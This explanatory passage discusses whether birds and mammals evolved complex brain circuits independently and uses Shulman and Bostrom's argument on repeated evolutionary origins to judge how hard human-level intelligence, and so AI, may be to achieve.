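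Birds and mammals that behave similarly may have inherited similar brain circuits from a common ancestor rather than evolved them separately. Two 2025 studies in Science examined this question. A group led by Fernando García-Moreno compared developing chick, gecko and mouse brains, and found that circuits that process the senses in similar ways in birds and mammals came from neurons that formed at different times and in different regions. This suggests that the circuits evolved separately. Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues found that birds share most types of inhibitory neuron, which quieten other neurons, with mammals and reptiles, but that many excitatory types have diverged. Advanced circuits therefore seem to have evolved more than once, but partly from inherited components.

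| Step | Known origins | Do repeated origins rule out extreme luck? |
|---|---|---|
| Life | One | No |
| Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | One | No |
| Eukaryotic cells | One | No |
| Multicellular life | Over 40 | Yes, at least for simple forms |
| Nervous systems | Probably one | No |
| Complex learning and tool use | Several | Yes, given early nervous systems and Earth's conditions |
| Human-level intelligence | One | No |

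The qualification about early nervous systems matters because all these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with eyes, which evolved many times but always use a family of light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. That ancestor's nervous system may have had some similarly important feature that was very unlikely to evolve. All these animals also lived on the same planet, so they shared any luck in its climate or geology.

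The existence of clever animals also doesn't show that human-level intelligence was an easy next step. An octopus's abilities may rest on a kind of brain that can't develop much further, just as a chess program can beat any person but do little else. The lack of a second human-level species is equally hard to interpret. Humans may have taken over the only way of life that could support such a species, and Neanderthals, who were perhaps about as intelligent, died out after modern humans spread.

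Shulman points out that an unlikely early step, such as the origin of multicellular life, matters less for AI because engineers don't have to repeat it. An unlikely step between crows and humans would matter more, as would a lucky feature of the first nervous systems that engineers have not noticed.
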